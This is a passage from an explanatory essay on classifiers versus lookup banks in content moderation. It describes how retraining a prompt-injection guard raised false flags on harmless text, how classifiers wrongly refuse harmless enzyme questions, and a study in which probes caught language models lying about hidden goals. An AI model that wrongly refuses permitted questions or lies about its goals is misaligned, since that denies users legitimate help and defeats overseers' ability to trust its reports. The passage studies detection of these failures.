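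### No entry to delete

Meta could stop every wrong removal of the Colombian police cartoon by deleting one bank entry. A neural network has no separate entry for the word "ignore" that its developers could delete. They can retrain it with more examples, but that may change its decisions about other inputs.

At one stage, Li and Liu added 435 training examples to help their guard recognise injections in unusual formats, such as spreadsheets and log files. The guard then caught 76.0% of attacks, up from 70.2%, but it also flagged 35.7% of the harmless sentences with trigger words, up from 24.8%. None of the added examples was mislabelled. Further training the finished guard on harmless sentences repaired only a third of the damage, and the researchers got the better result only by retraining from scratch.

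A classifier's mistakes are also harder to notice. Wrongly refused questions about enzymes don't share a bank entry that a company could use to group the complaints, and they may have few words in common. To find them, a company would have to group refusals by topic or type of user and have specialists read a sample. It could then keep the harmless questions as tests for the classifier's next version.

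In return, a classifier can learn things that no bank could record. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two versions of a language model with different hidden goals. Both versions denied having a particular goal in the same words, but only one was lying. A probe reading the models' internal numbers caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the true denials. The researchers had trained the probe mainly on other conversations, in which the context showed whether a statement was false, so it had probably learned something more general than how to tell these two models apart.

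The probe could succeed because whether a denial is a lie depends on something about the model that leaves traces in it. Whether a user's request is harmful may depend on facts that leave no trace in the model. If a researcher's contract with a bank permits her to test its website but she doesn't mention this, no probe can find that permission in the model.
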